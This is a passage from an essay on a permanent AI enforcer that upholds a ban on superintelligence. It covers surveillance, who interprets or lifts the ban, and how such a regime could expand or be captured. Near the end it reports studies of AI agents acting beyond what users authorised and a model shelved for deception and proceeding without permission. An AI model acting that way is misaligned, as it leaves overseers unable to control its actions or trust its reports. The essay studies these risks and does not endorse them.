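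A ban on superintelligence suits a permanent AI enforcer because it forbids the systems the enforcer could not supervise. But the ban also protects the enforcer's own supremacy, even if the founders only wanted to prevent extinction.

### Protecting the enforcer

An enforcer that somebody can defeat won't last. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman write that a dominant institution would plausibly have to prevent others from having weapons of mass destruction, rival institutions from reaching similar strength, and anyone from leaving for unclaimed parts of space. Their reasons apply to any enforcer that is meant to last, however short its rule.

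Only worldwide destruction could end an institution with copies everywhere, so the enforcer would have to keep weapons capable of that out of other people's hands. The authors point out that any civilisation that wanted to survive would have to do the same, so the burden isn't unique to lock-in. That is a fair reply to someone who objects to policing weapons, but the enforcer's job still expands from AI to include engineered viruses and nuclear arsenals. The authors are least sure about cybersecurity, because a hack might do worldwide damage in a centralised world but not in a decentralised one.

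A rival power would need an army or an industrial base large enough to resist the enforcer. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that this would be hard to build and easy to detect, even without much surveillance, because the enforcer could start with a very large lead. But if the economy under the enforcer grew a thousandfold over ten thousand years, a force that was once overwhelming might become small by comparison. To keep its lead, the enforcer would have to grow as well or hold back everybody else's growth, so founders who wanted a small, unobtrusive enforcer would have to accept that it might not stay small.

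Emigrants could settle out of the enforcer's reach and grow strong enough to challenge it. Under a ban on superintelligence the danger is more direct, because they could break the ban as soon as they had the factories, and any response from home would arrive decades late. If the enforcer occupied every reachable place first, departures would no longer matter. Otherwise it has to control who leaves.

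The enforcer could control departures without forbidding them, by letting any ship leave that carried a copy of the enforcer. The settlers could then found whatever society they liked, as long as it followed the rule. But the enforcer would need to know about every launch. The interstellar probes that MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine weigh only a kilogram each, so it couldn't just count large starships. It would have to watch any machine powerful enough to send a small object out of the solar system at high speed.

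An enforcer whose founders wanted only to stop unsanctioned superintelligence would therefore also forbid weapons that could destroy the enforcer, powers that could match it, and unlicensed departures. None of these bans rules out peaceful change. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman note that an institution could make revolution impossible and still let people change the system by voting.

### Watching everybody

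All of this is manageable while the dangerous projects need big factories and rare chips. If they didn't, the enforcer would have to look for them in people's homes. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom supposes that some future discovery might let a small group, or even one person, cause mass destruction with easily available means. He argues that a world that made such a discovery would probably need extremely effective preventive policing, together with global governance, to avoid devastation.

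Bostrom's most extreme illustration is a "high-tech panopticon" in which everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Software interprets the recordings in real time, and human officers review anything it marks as suspicious. He expects the falling prices of cameras, data transmission and computing to make surveillance on this scale affordable, and he acknowledges that a tyrant could use it just as well.

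The cost depends on how much attention each person gets. *AGI and Lock-in* considers an even more thorough scheme, in which one human-level AI watches each person all the time. In 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent eight A100 chips, which together probably match or exceed the processing speed of a human brain. At that price, constant surveillance would cost about $88,000 a year per person, or $700 trillion a year for eight billion people, about seven times the size of the 2022 world economy. The price of computation has historically fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade. After ten years at the fast rate, the cost would be $2.3 trillion a year. At the slow rate it would still be larger than the whole world economy of 2022. *AGI and Lock-in* also expects AGI to make the world so much richer that constant surveillance would eventually take up only a small part of what it produced.

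However, a ban on superintelligence might keep the watchers expensive. The MIRI draft forbids research into more efficient AI chips and better ways of making them, and that research would be an obvious way to make the watchers cheaper. An enforcer would need a second exemption from its own ban to provide human-level watchers for everyone.

Policing a ban on superintelligence might not be very expensive, because simple software could do nearly all the watching. The software could delete what it saw and report only breaches, so no official would see the rest. Bostrom suggests further protections, such as blurring intimate images and hiding identities unless an investigation needs them. An institution that stored its rule in many checked copies could store the limits on its monitoring in the same way, so that a later official couldn't secretly widen the search. These measures would protect against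 misuse of the recordings more reliably than human police forces can.

Software that watches everyone for forbidden research would still make mistakes. If, to use an invented figure, it wrongly suspected one person in a million each day, it would raise 8,000 false alarms a day in a population of eight billion, and each would bring an investigator into somebody's private life. The software would also have to recognise forbidden research. In the MIRI draft, this is hard enough to need a permanent division of experts, who interpret the boundary and move it as the science changes. People who know that software is always watching them may also behave differently, even if it never reports anything.

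A better reason to expect an AI police force to intrude less than a human one is that it may not need to censor. Human dictatorships usually censor, partly because their soldiers and officials can change their minds. If loyal machines did every essential job, the regime would have little to fear from what people believed. It could tolerate newspapers that demanded its abolition, since their readers could not abolish it by force. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman therefore think that control of ideas is fairly likely to be unnecessary.

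They allow two partial exceptions. One, which they consider unlikely, is that some AI systems might stay loyal only if they never encountered certain arguments. The other is that the enforcer might rely on AI that was not the best possible, and would then have to suppress the development of anything better. The second exception always applies to a ban on superintelligence, because the ban exists to suppress better AI. The ban also covers knowledge of how to train more capable systems with less computation, which people can write down, so the enforcer would have to keep some papers out of circulation even if all its machines were perfectly loyal. It would still censor much less than a dictatorship does, since it could leave religion, politics and nearly all of science alone.

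### How much of this founders could avoid

Founders could leave out the broad mandates in Goertzel's AI Nanny, such as ending disease and scarcity, because the ban doesn't depend on them. They would still need a measurable precursor to superintelligence, a way to detect breaches, and a ban on violent challenges to the enforcer. They would also need to control departures unless the enforcer had already reached every place people might go. Removing any of these would make the rule impossible to apply in time or allow somebody to defeat the enforcer.

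The amount of surveillance between these limits depends on how little computation a superintelligence needs, which nobody knows. There is some reason to worry that it needs very little. The largest cluster that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored can do about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, which is probably at least as fast as a human brain, according to the figures in *AGI and Lock-in*. A brain that did 10^15 operations a second for twenty years would do about 6 × 10^23 operations in total, which is below the limit for a training run. The comparison is loose because evolution had already shaped the brain before the twenty years began, and no human is a superintelligence. Still, people learn from far less data than current AI systems do, which Scher and colleagues take as evidence that much more efficient methods exist.

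If methods for building superintelligence on small computers do exist, the length of the ban matters a great deal. The MIRI research ban has to keep them undiscovered for a few decades, in a field where probably hundreds of people are critical to the most advanced work. A permanent ban would have to keep every later generation from finding them, including people who rediscover them through other sciences. If it failed once, the enforcer would have to start monitoring small computers. A ban that is fairly unobtrusive as a thirty-year treaty could therefore become extremely intrusive if the same text had to hold for a million years.

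Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse a system that centralises AI hardware and tracks researchers, but argue that the present course is more dangerous, because a private company might build an aligned superintelligence and leave perhaps one to ten people in control of it. They also propose safeguards such as multilateral control and narrowly defined powers. Their argument is stronger for a temporary halt, which leaves time to set up better institutions, than for a permanent AI enforcer, which would itself concentrate power to an unprecedented degree.

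The enforcer might not need to watch people if it built the restriction into the chips, so that no computer could run a forbidden program. Scher calls something like this the gold standard, but says that today's chips aren't secure enough to resist a determined government that owns them. An enforcer that made all the chips itself would have a better chance. People could then keep their privacy, but they would depend on the enforcer for every powerful computer they used.

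## Who interprets the ban and who may lift it

An enforcer that made every chip could stop forbidden programs from running, but somebody would still have to decide which programs the ban covers. Under a ban on "unsanctioned superintelligence", later generations would have to judge whether something counts as a superintelligence and whether anybody with the authority to permit it has done so. Founders who promise to decide only one thing need to say who will make these judgements, because whoever makes them could stretch the ban to cover almost any unusual mind, or end it.

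### Cases the founders did not foresee

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explains why rules leave some cases unsettled in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of his book *The Concept of Law* (1961). His example is a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule plainly covers cars and buses, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or an electric toy car. Hart calls this uncertainty "open texture", and he thinks no drafting can remove it. Lawmakers could add a second rule for interpreting "vehicle", but that rule would also contain general words.

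Hart gives two reasons why longer rules don't solve the problem. Lawmakers can't foresee every combination of facts, and they haven't decided what they want in cases they haven't imagined. The people who banned vehicles from the park preferred quiet to cars, but they never chose between quiet and the pleasure children take in toy cars, so a judge must make that choice.

Most cases need no such choice. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, explains that Hart was arguing against the legal realists, who thought that legal rules settle very little. Hart believed they focused too much on difficult appeals and too little on everyday law that nobody disputes. A ban on superintelligence would also have plenty of easy cases. But Hart's easy cases are easy because they are familiar and keep recurring, and after a hundred thousand years of new technology, few cases may resemble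 those the founders knew.

Suppose implants and gene therapy make a woman far better than any other human at nearly all intellectual work. If only artificial minds count as superintelligence, her brain seems exempt. If chips do a tenth of her thinking, she is probably still a person with a device, but if they do 99% of it, that is much less obvious. Some supporters of a ban would welcome her, because they hope more intelligent humans could work out how to build superintelligence safely. An enforcer that ruled against her would have to remove part of her mind.

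Suppose a thousand uploaded minds (computer emulations of particular human brains) merge so completely that they share their memories and think as one. Their abilities came from brain scans, so there may be no training run for inspectors to measure. If uploads are people, the merger looks like an extremely close marriage, and undoing it might kill somebody. If they are only software, the merger has created a program that may outthink every human, which the founders wanted to prevent.

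A thousand ordinary AI systems, each legal and none trained any further, could also work together closely enough to act as one. Collective ability can't be enough on its own to make them a superintelligence, since a large university outperforms every individual human and nobody calls it one. The thousand systems might qualify under a definition based on far exceeding humans at nearly all intellectual work, but they might not under the definition in Scher and colleagues, which depends on the ability to destroy humanity. A broad ruling would also cover the enforcer, which is itself a large number of AI systems acting together, unless the founders had exempted it.

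Judges could avoid these choices by fixing the rule's meaning permanently, for example by saying that only a training run above a certain size counts. Hart calls this formalism. It makes the law predictable, but it settles future cases "in the dark", before anybody knows what is at stake in them. That threshold would let the woman, the merged uploads and the thousand AI systems go ahead whether or not they were dangerous.

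### Asking the founders

*AGI and Lock-in* suggests that the freshly reset copies the institution would consult on large decisions could also rule on new cases, a remedy no human legal system has had. They could include emulations of human brains as well as copies of the original AI. Each copy learns only what it needs to judge the case. Some can advise on how to brief the others, and then they all discuss the case. The AI systems that do the everyday work try to act as this slower process would recommend, so the institution doesn't have to run it every time.

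In an essay for Forethought, MacAskill compares having a permanent AI interpret the ban to conjuring up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask them what the US Constitution means, instead of relying on the Supreme Court. The attraction is that nobody could pack the court with new judges, and people would have the same judge in the millionth year as in the first.

In 1791 Hamilton argued that the Constitution allowed Congress to charter a national bank, and Madison argued that it didn't. As president in 1816, Madison signed a bill chartering one. If the country had consulted a copy of a founder's brain, the answer would have depended on which founder was copied and at what age. A majority vote among copies of many founders would produce a decision, but whoever chose which founders to copy would have a large influence on it.

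The copies would also need to understand the world they were judging. After a hundred thousand years of change, someone from the founders' time would have to learn what merged minds are and how people live with them before ruling on them, which could take years of study. A copy that learns too little will misjudge the facts, but one that learns a great deal is no longer quite the original and could drift in the way the reset was supposed to prevent.

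Hart's argument raises a deeper problem. If the founders never decided what they wanted in a case, their copies can't report a decision. They can only make a new one, and the founders would then be legislating long after their deaths. This gives an argument against using them as judges:

1. The wording of the ban does not settle every case.
2. To settle the others, a judge must weigh the danger against something else, such as people's freedom to change their own minds.
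3. A copy of a founder will weigh these things as the founder would, using all of the founder's values.
4. The ruling binds everybody in the enforcer's territory, and nobody can overturn it.
5. So the founders' wider values govern every case that the wording leaves open.

The third premise is hard to deny, because the copies are consulted in order to judge as the founders would. Two groups of founders could adopt identical bans even though one believes uploads are people and the other thinks of them as recordings. Copies of the first group would probably let the uploads merge, and copies of the second would probably separate them. In either case, the founders would have decided whether uploads have rights, although the ban doesn't mention the subject.

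This conclusion is limited in scope, because nobody would need to ask the copies about taxes or the marriage of ordinary humans, and the founders' opinions on those subjects would have no effect. But the cases left open concern what counts as a person and how far people may alter themselves, which later generations might care about most. The founders' bias would also never average out, as it can when human judges with different prejudices replace one another. One hard case per century for a million years would mean ten thousand rulings from the same few minds, and a majority vote of copies would remove their random errors but not their shared biases.

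*AGI and Lock-in* allows that all institutions that take philosophy seriously enough might end up behaving in much the same way, wherever they started. It would then matter much less whose brains the founders copied, which would weaken this argument. But an institution that resets its judges after every case gives them very little time to converge.

### Judges who know only the purpose

*AGI and Lock-in* describes a stored AI that would have a strong understanding of the institution's purpose and a huge amount of data about the founders for predicting what they would have thought. Founders could instead give the AI only the understanding of the purpose and leave out the data about themselves.

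Hart's critic Lon Fuller thought that judges always need to know a rule's purpose. He asked whether the ban on vehicles would stop patriots from putting a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle, but Fuller argued that nobody could tell whether the rule applied to it without knowing what the rule was for. Schauer notes that the purpose a reasonable person would see in a law is very different from its drafters' intentions. He adds that Fuller's approach to unclear cases constrains judges more than Hart's does, in theory if not in practice.

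If the ban is meant to stop anyone from building something that could kill or rule everybody, the judge can ask whether the enhanced woman, the merged uploads or the thousand AI systems could do that. It wouldn't have to decide first whether uploads are people, so it would need far fewer of the founders' opinions.

The enforcer would still need some of its founders' values. They might describe the ban's purpose as preventing extinction, keeping humans in charge, or preventing anybody from gaining total power. The enhanced woman could be a threat if the purpose is to prevent total power, but not if it is to keep humans in charge, since she is human. The founders would have to state their choice in a sentence that everyone could read, which is much better than hiding it inside a copied brain.

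Knowing a rule's purpose also doesn't settle how much to give up for it. A judge who knows that a park is meant to be quiet must still decide how much noise to accept for the sake of the children. A judge that cared only about preventing extinction would have no reason to accept even a tiny risk, so it would forbid all three projects and probably many others. If the founders gave it other things to care about, such as personal freedom, they would have to say how much each one mattered, and so would build their wider values into it after all.

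A default of permission, under which the judge forbids only what clearly falls under the ban, would avoid this. Many courts similarly read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour. But suppose a doubtful project has a probability q of causing a catastrophe with loss L, and otherwise brings a benefit V. Permitting it is worthwhile only if qL is smaller than (1 − q)V. L is usually limited when a court acquits a guilty defendant, but here it could be the whole future of humanity, so a one-in-a-thousand chance might be far too high. Ambitious builders would also design their projects to be doubtful so that the judge would allow them.

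Under the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues, the head of the treaty's technical body can immediately tighten the limits on training, chip clusters or research if waiting would be dangerous, but the change lasts only thirty days unless the council that governs the treaty approves it. Founders could similarly let an AI enforcer halt a doubtful project for a fixed period, after which the project would go ahead unless a body of living people confirmed the halt. This seems to me the best of the remedies, because the people who have to live with the ruling would make it. But the body could let any project through by doing nothing, so it would nearly have the power to lift the ban.

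### Who can say yes

The best-known conditions for lifting a ban come from the Statement on Superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, released it in October 2025, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The statement, which Hardin (2026) gives in full in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would stay in place until scientists broadly agree that developers will proceed safely and keep control of the result, and until there is "strong public buy-in".

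Even the text's signatories describe it differently. In Hardin, the AI researcher Stuart Russell says it only proposes requiring adequate safety measures and isn't a ban or a moratorium in the usual sense. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, describes it as an unequivocal call for a global ban and contrasts it with the temporary pause campaigners requested in 2023. The text supports both descriptions because it sets conditions for lifting the ban but doesn't require anyone to lift it once they are met.

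It also doesn't name anyone to judge whether the conditions hold. That is normal for a public appeal, but an AI enforcer would need to know which scientists count, how many may dissent, and whose support amounts to public buy-in. The institute's own poll found that 64% of Americans thought superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement that it was safe and controllable. But Americans are a small minority of the people a global ban would bind, and future settlers would have had no say. If the enforcer suppressed too much AI research, scientists might also never get the evidence they needed to agree.

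People disagree about whether the MIRI draft has an exit plan. Scher and colleagues suggest possible conditions for ending the halt: a research field with a years-long record of solving AI alignment problems, established agreement that the methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious development project under global monitoring. Governments might also want answers to unemployment and concentration of power. In their staged version, the world first works on these problems and then builds superintelligence safely, but they leave the exact conditions open.

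Critics who prefer a slower, controlled build-up of AI say this isn't a plan, and that stopping most AI research would also delay the safety research needed to lift the ban. Defenders reply that the draft creates a body that can change the rules once somebody makes a convincing case that a system is safe. They think people will know far more by then than anyone drafting conditions now.

The draft settles who decides, as its defenders say. Its first article forbids superintelligence outright, so lifting the ban would take an amendment. Every council member must agree to an amendment, so the United States and China could each block one. Other countries can only recommend changes. But the critics are right that the text sets no standard for the decision. The council could lift the ban because superintelligence had become safe, or because both governments feared that a secret project elsewhere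 was about to succeed. Scher and colleagues admit that leaders may one day have to decide whether to lift it for the second reason.

An open-ended arrangement of this kind is reasonable for a treaty meant to last decades. An enforcer meant to last a million years needs an authority that can survive the disappearance of both countries. Founders have at least six options:

| Who or what can end the ban | What it freezes | Who gains | How somebody could capture it |
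|---|---|---|---|
| The founders, for ever | Their judgement of when superintelligence is safe | The founders, who can give themselves permission | A secret override, or control of what their copies learn |
| An elected body | The voting rules, including who counts as a voter | Majorities and large populations | Winning one election, or creating new voters |
| A supermajority of settlements | The ban, unless opinion changes almost everywhere | Any large minority that likes the ban | Founding many tiny settlements |
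| A fixed safety test | The founders' scientific understanding | Builders rich enough to pass | Training systems to pass the test |
| Expiry after a set time | Only the date | Whoever is best prepared on that date | Extending the ban, or preparing in secret |
| Nobody | The ban itself | People who don't need superintelligence | Reinterpreting the definition |

Founders who kept the power for themselves could use the ban to protect their own monopoly by forbidding everyone else's superintelligence and then permitting theirs. They might also cheat from the start by secretly programming the system to obey only them. Goertzel considers this objection to his AI Nanny and replies that other people, suspecting such a plot, would probably capture and torture the developers for the password, which gives the developers a reason not to try it. That isn't very reassuring, because it assumes that somebody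 might seize control of the world in this way. His other suggestion, to develop the system through an open, international and democratic process, is much better.

An elected body would at least give later generations a say, though its founders would have to decide who can vote. If uploads can vote and copying them is easy, a party short of votes can copy its supporters. If only the original of each upload can vote, the founders have decided whether a copy is a separate person, which is the kind of question they were trying to leave open.

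Distance makes elections even harder. A body on Earth would choose for settlers fifty light-years away who couldn't take part in the debate. But if each settlement could choose for itself, one mistake might endanger everybody. If each of a thousand settlements had an independent 1% chance of wrongly permitting a dangerous project, the chance that at least one would do so would be 99.996%.

Requiring a supermajority almost removes that danger, because hundreds of settlements would have to make the same mistake. It also makes change very slow. With settlements up to fifty light-years from Earth, a ballot organised there would take at least a century to reach everyone and return. Under a two-thirds rule, 334 settlements out of a thousand could block the change. Founders would also need to define what counts as a settlement, or one faction could gain votes by settling a few asteroids with its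 supporters. Since the enforcer may have to license departures, whoever controlled the licences could decide who would be voting in a thousand years.

A fixed safety test wouldn't depend on voters, because the enforcer would permit any system that passed, whoever built it. But the founders would have to write the test before anyone had built a superintelligence, and a dangerous system that was good at deception might pass it. They could avoid this by making the test so strict that nothing could pass, but then the ban would be permanent in practice. A test would work better as one of several requirements for lifting the ban.

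### A ban with an end date

Expiry seems the least presumptuous choice, since the founders claim no authority over anyone living after a certain date. Goertzel gives his AI nanny 200 years, a figure he admits is somewhat arbitrary. If people still don't know how to launch a good Singularity by then, he suggests relaunching it for another couple of centuries, perhaps with a more sophisticated condition for giving up control.

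That may be impossible in his own design. The nanny has to hand over to a more intelligent AI whether or not anyone has learned to make such an AI safe. After the handover, people could relaunch the nanny only if its successor let them. His wording also has an open texture. "Within 200 years" seems to allow an early handover, but he assumes the nanny would stay for the full term when he replies to people impatient for a solved Singularity. If the nanny read the clause literally, it might hand over much earlier than he expected.

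If the ban had a known end date, any group that wanted to build the first superintelligence would also spend the last decades designing one and collecting the parts, as far as the rules allowed. When the ban ended, the race it was meant to prevent could begin, with better-prepared competitors. People who foresaw this would have a good reason to extend the ban.

History suggests that treaty extensions are common enough to worry about. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, and its members extended it indefinitely in 1995. Agreements with no end date can also collapse. The 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles had no end date, but the United States left in 2019, accusing Russia of violating it. Because states can ignore or abandon treaties, a treaty's written duration is a poor guide to how long it will last. An AI enforcer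 would stick to the text, so the choice of an expiry clause would matter far more.

Founders would have to choose whether the ban lapses or continues when voters can't agree. Slightly more than a third of voters could end the ban if renewing it takes a two-thirds vote, or keep it forever if ending it takes a two-thirds vote. I think requiring two-thirds to end it is safer as long as later generations can really vote again, because ending the ban by mistake could be irreversible, while keeping it by mistake would prolong it by only one term.

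Giving nobody the power to lift the ban would be the hardest arrangement to capture, because there would be no permission to buy or steal. A judge could still let a superintelligence through by ruling that it was something else. There would also be no way to correct the founders if they were wrong about the danger. Few supporters of a ban want this arrangement, and both MIRI and Goertzel expect the restraint to end.

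### Stable against everything except a vote

A permanent enforcer doesn't have to be as inflexible as the last option suggests. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that it might be good for an institution to be stable against everything except a few "endorsed sources of change", such as democratic voting or moral reflection. The founders would store a different goal, telling the enforcer to uphold the ban until a specified process ended it and to stop anybody from interfering with that process. The methods that could preserve a ban for a million years would then preserve people's ability to end it, so the ban might last only fifty years even if the enforcer lasted far longer.

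The enforcer wouldn't need to be persuaded that lifting the ban was a good idea. An election official can count votes for a party she dislikes, and an AI could do the same, so its own values could stay fixed while the population's changed. But it would need to know what a fair vote was, and to recognise and stop bribery, threats and fake voters. That would give it a good deal to police besides superintelligence, and the terms "bribery" and "threat" have open texture too.

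Moral reflection would be harder to use. A vote produces a count, but people who have reflected for a century may still disagree about what they have concluded, and somebody would have to report the result to the enforcer. If an institution that shielded its AI systems from unsettling arguments also kept those arguments from the public, it would block the source of change it was supposed to protect.

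Combining several of these authorities looks better than relying on one. The Statement on Superintelligence pairs scientific agreement with public support, so anyone who wanted to lift the ban improperly would have to corrupt both. Founders could add a vote at fixed intervals so that no official could prevent the question from coming up. The MIRI draft has a review conference every three years, although its council doesn't have to accept any amendment that other countries recommend. *AGI and Lock-in* points out that founders needn't decide everything at the start, and could make the arrangement stable for a few decades, then extend it gradually as people became more confident about what they wanted.

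None of this guarantees that later voters could change their minds. MacAskill writes in Forethought that he expects people will eventually be able to choose the preferences of the AI systems they create, and probably those of their own children. A generation that approved of the ban could make sure its descendants did too. The enforcer could then hold an honest vote every century and get the same result each time, unless the founders had also forbidden parents to design their children's opinions.

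## Whether a narrow rule would stay narrow

Suppose the founders set up the enforcer correctly, with a one-sentence rule, the few extra bans it needs to survive, and a fair procedure for lifting the rule. A sceptic could still say that this minimal regime will grow into a broad one, because anything strong enough to uphold one rule for a million years will end up deciding much more.

A narrow rule could come to have broad effects in three ways, and a reply to one may be useless against another. In creep, the enforcer extends its own remit, as if a nuclear inspectorate began to police chemistry. In capture, the people who control the enforcer use its power for something else, such as crushing an opposition party. In a frozen head start, the rule stays exactly as written, but it preserves the distribution of power that existed when it took effect, and that distribution then determines most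 other things.

### Lock-in escape velocity

In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill explains how a temporary hold on power could become permanent. Suppose the leaders of a new world government can make it very likely that they will stay in power for 10 years. They use those years to make it very likely that they will stay for another 20, and then use the 20 to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

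If the first term lasts ten years and each later term is twice as long as the one before, seventeen terms add up to about 1.3 million years. With a made-up 95% chance of surviving each term, the leaders would have about a 42% chance of surviving all seventeen. This works only because the risk per year keeps falling, with the same 5% risk spread over ten years in the first term and 655,360 years in the last. If the risk per term also halved each time, the chance of lasting forever would be about 90%. A ten-year institution could therefore be enough to begin with, as long as it got better at surviving.

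MacAskill adds that lock-in could become more extensive the longer it lasts. A group might at first only secure its hold on power and fix particular laws later. Or the whole world might commit only to some minimal moral norms, which could "inexorably lead to more thoroughgoing lock-in over time".

That remark directly challenges the narrow restraint regime, but MacAskill offers it as a possibility, in one sentence, and doesn't say what would cause the regime to police more things over time. The doubling sequence explains why a regime might last, since each term gives its leaders the means to secure the next, but not why a regime that polices one thing in its first term should police ten in its fifth.

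He does suggest a motive. People who have entrenched themselves for a short time will ask why they shouldn't continue a little longer, and they may think it reckless to leave the future open to somebody worse. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that continuing may also be cheap, because many of the costs of stability are largely fixed, such as setting up central enforcement of international agreements and continuous vetting of essential AI systems. Once a society has paid them, much greater stability might cost little more, although Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman allow that other costs could rise. A ban on superintelligence would require much of the same spending. Software that already searches every data centre for forbidden training runs could also search for forbidden newspapers at almost no extra cost.

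MacAskill also thinks the United States Constitution might be an early example. Its liberal values have survived for more than two centuries in modified but recognisable form. If the United States won a race to superintelligence and then built AI-enforced institutions on those values, the founders of 1787 would have shaped the very long-term future without planning to.

### Creep

Human agencies often grow because growth suits the people who work in them. In 1955 the historian C. Northcote Parkinson, in the essay that introduced Parkinson's law, compared the British navy of 1914 with that of 1928. The number of large warships in service fell by about two-thirds, while the number of Admiralty officials rose by 78%. Parkinson argued that officials want more subordinates and make work for one another.

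Bostrom warns against assuming that a singleton would behave like a bureaucracy, and the fact that an AI enforcer has no career to advance supports his warning. But he says only that some possible singletons would tend to expand their powers and others might not. That refutes the claim that expansion is inevitable but doesn't show how likely it is.

An enforcer that doesn't seek power for its own sake could still expand to serve its goal. *AGI and Lock-in* assumes that its institution has a drive to maintain its own dominance, at least as a means to its other goals. Suppose an enforcer's goal is to make the probability of an unsanctioned superintelligence as low as possible. After it has secured the data centres, it can lower the probability a little further by inspecting home computers. Vetting physics courses would lower it a little more, and the enforcer could end up running the universities.

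Founders could keep the rule narrow by limiting the means as well as stating the end. The enforcer might have orders to inspect computing clusters above a certain size, stop any training run over the limit, and do nothing else. Checked copies of the original AI would preserve these limits as faithfully as the ban itself. A supervisor restored from the original could then compare the enforcer's actions with what the founders allowed. Human institutions have never had this check on officials who disregard inconvenient limits.

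Keeping checked copies of an enforcer doesn't stop its concepts from drifting as it learns. It might come to interpret "computing cluster" more broadly even if no bit in the copies changed, and the founders' wider values could enter through its rulings on unclear cases. The copies would also preserve a badly drafted limit as faithfully as a good one.

A harder problem with strict limits is that an enforcer may need new powers to keep enforcing the same rule. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which carries out inspections under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, used to concentrate on the nuclear material that governments declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors found that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme, some of it at a site they had been visiting. In 1997 the agency's board approved a model agreement that gave inspectors more information and access to more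 places. The prohibition hadn't changed, but policing it properly took more intrusion than anyone had provided for when the treaty took effect in 1970.

Each government had to accept the new agreement separately, and some haven't. An enforcer that nobody can resist wouldn't need anyone's consent unless its founders had required it. The inspectors' experience helps explain why an enforcer would seek wider powers, but it is a poor guide to how easily the enforcer could get them.

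Courts are a closer comparison for how a rule's scope can grow, because judges have sometimes interpreted a few unamendable words broadly. Article 79(3) of Germany's 1949 constitution, the Basic Law, is a single sentence forbidding amendments that affect the division of the country into states, the states' participation in making laws, or the principles in Articles 1 and 20. Those articles protect human dignity and establish a democratic and social federal state.

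In 1970 the Federal Constitutional Court read the clause narrowly. It upheld an amendment that allowed secret surveillance of communications without any appeal to a court, though three of the eight judges dissented. In 2009, ruling on the European Union's Lisbon Treaty, the court read the same clause much more broadly. It held that European integration must leave the German parliament enough room to make its own decisions, and it listed especially sensitive fields that the clause itself does not mention: criminal law, the use of force, taxing and spending, social policy, and culturally important matters such as schools and family law. The court let Germany ratify the treaty but required a stronger role for parliament first.

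In 1973 India's Supreme Court decided by seven votes to six that parliament could not amend the constitution in ways that destroyed its "basic structure", although the text contained no such restriction. In 2015 the court used this doctrine to strike down an amendment that would have given politicians a larger part in choosing senior judges. In effect, it used an unwritten limit to protect its own control over appointments. An AI enforcer might similarly find that its rule implied a ban on anything that weakened the enforcer. But a rule that expands can protect people from a government as well as burden them. In 1975 the same doctrine helped the court strike down an amendment meant to put the prime minister's disputed election beyond the reach of judges.

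An AI enforcer would probably expand its rule more slowly than a court would, because the same judge could interpret the rule indefinitely. But any expansion would be much harder to reverse, because the enforcer would carry out its own rulings. Courts depend on other people to carry out theirs, governments can appoint different judges, and Article 146 of Germany's Basic Law allows the German people to replace it with a new constitution.

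Evidence suggests that AI agents can overstep without any bureaucratic motive. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built 286 tasks from 44 documented cases in which an agent had done more than its user authorised. Agents overstepped in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. They did so more often under ordinary pressures than when somebody had planted malicious instructions, and more reasoning effort made almost no difference overall. The rate was 14.0% in runs where the agent consulted the user before completing the task. The tasks imitate known failures, so these rates probably overstate how often agents overstep in everyday use. *DelegationBench* (2026), a benchmark of when agents should ask before acting, also points out that Zhang and Li's test covers only one kind of error.

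Newer models aren't reliably better at staying within their authorised scope. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, did this better than its predecessor. Later that month the company shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. In Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, describes a trade-off between staying within scope and persisting when a task becomes difficult. Founders would face a severe version of this trade-off, because they want an enforcer that never gives up. But they could use slower and more expensive checks than a company selling a product, so the failures of 2026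 are weak evidence about what a careful institution could build.

### Capture

In 1991 the United Nations Security Council created a commission to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. In 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used the inspections to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. If the reports are right, a powerful member used access granted for one purpose to serve another, even though the inspectors' formal task never grew.

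Bostrom's point about bureaucracies doesn't help here, because even if the enforcer has no wish to expand, the people who give it orders may want it to. Forethought's doubling sequence is about leaders who use each term in power to secure the next, so it describes capture better than creep. MacAskill also expects that advanced medicine or uploading could let such leaders live indefinitely, which would give them a personal reason to stay in control even if they didn't care what happened after their deaths.

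Checked copies of the enforcer's instructions prevent a leader from altering them secretly, but they don't restrain a leader whom the instructions tell the enforcer to obey. If the instructions let a council add prohibitions, an error-corrected enforcer will enforce every prohibition the council adds, including a ban on criticising the council.

The founders could give nobody the authority to redirect the enforcer. *AGI and Lock-in* describes how groups with very different values might agree on a compromise, build AI systems that embody it, and give those systems the military power to enforce it. No group could then take control of the enforcer, but the people living under it also couldn't stop it if it began to apply its rule more broadly than intended. Protecting the enforcer from capture therefore makes such expansion more dangerous.

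A one-way power would reduce this conflict. A council of living people could remove tasks from the enforcer and stop particular operations, but it could never add a task. Capturing the council would then be much less rewarding, because a captured council could at worst weaken the ban. That could still be disastrous if whoever captured the council wanted to build a superintelligence, so the power to narrow the remit would need the same protections as the power to lift the ban. The council would also be unable to do what the nuclear agency did in 1997, when it gave inspectors new powers because the old ones had stopped working, so founders would have to choose between a rule that might become unenforceable and a remit that somebody could widen.

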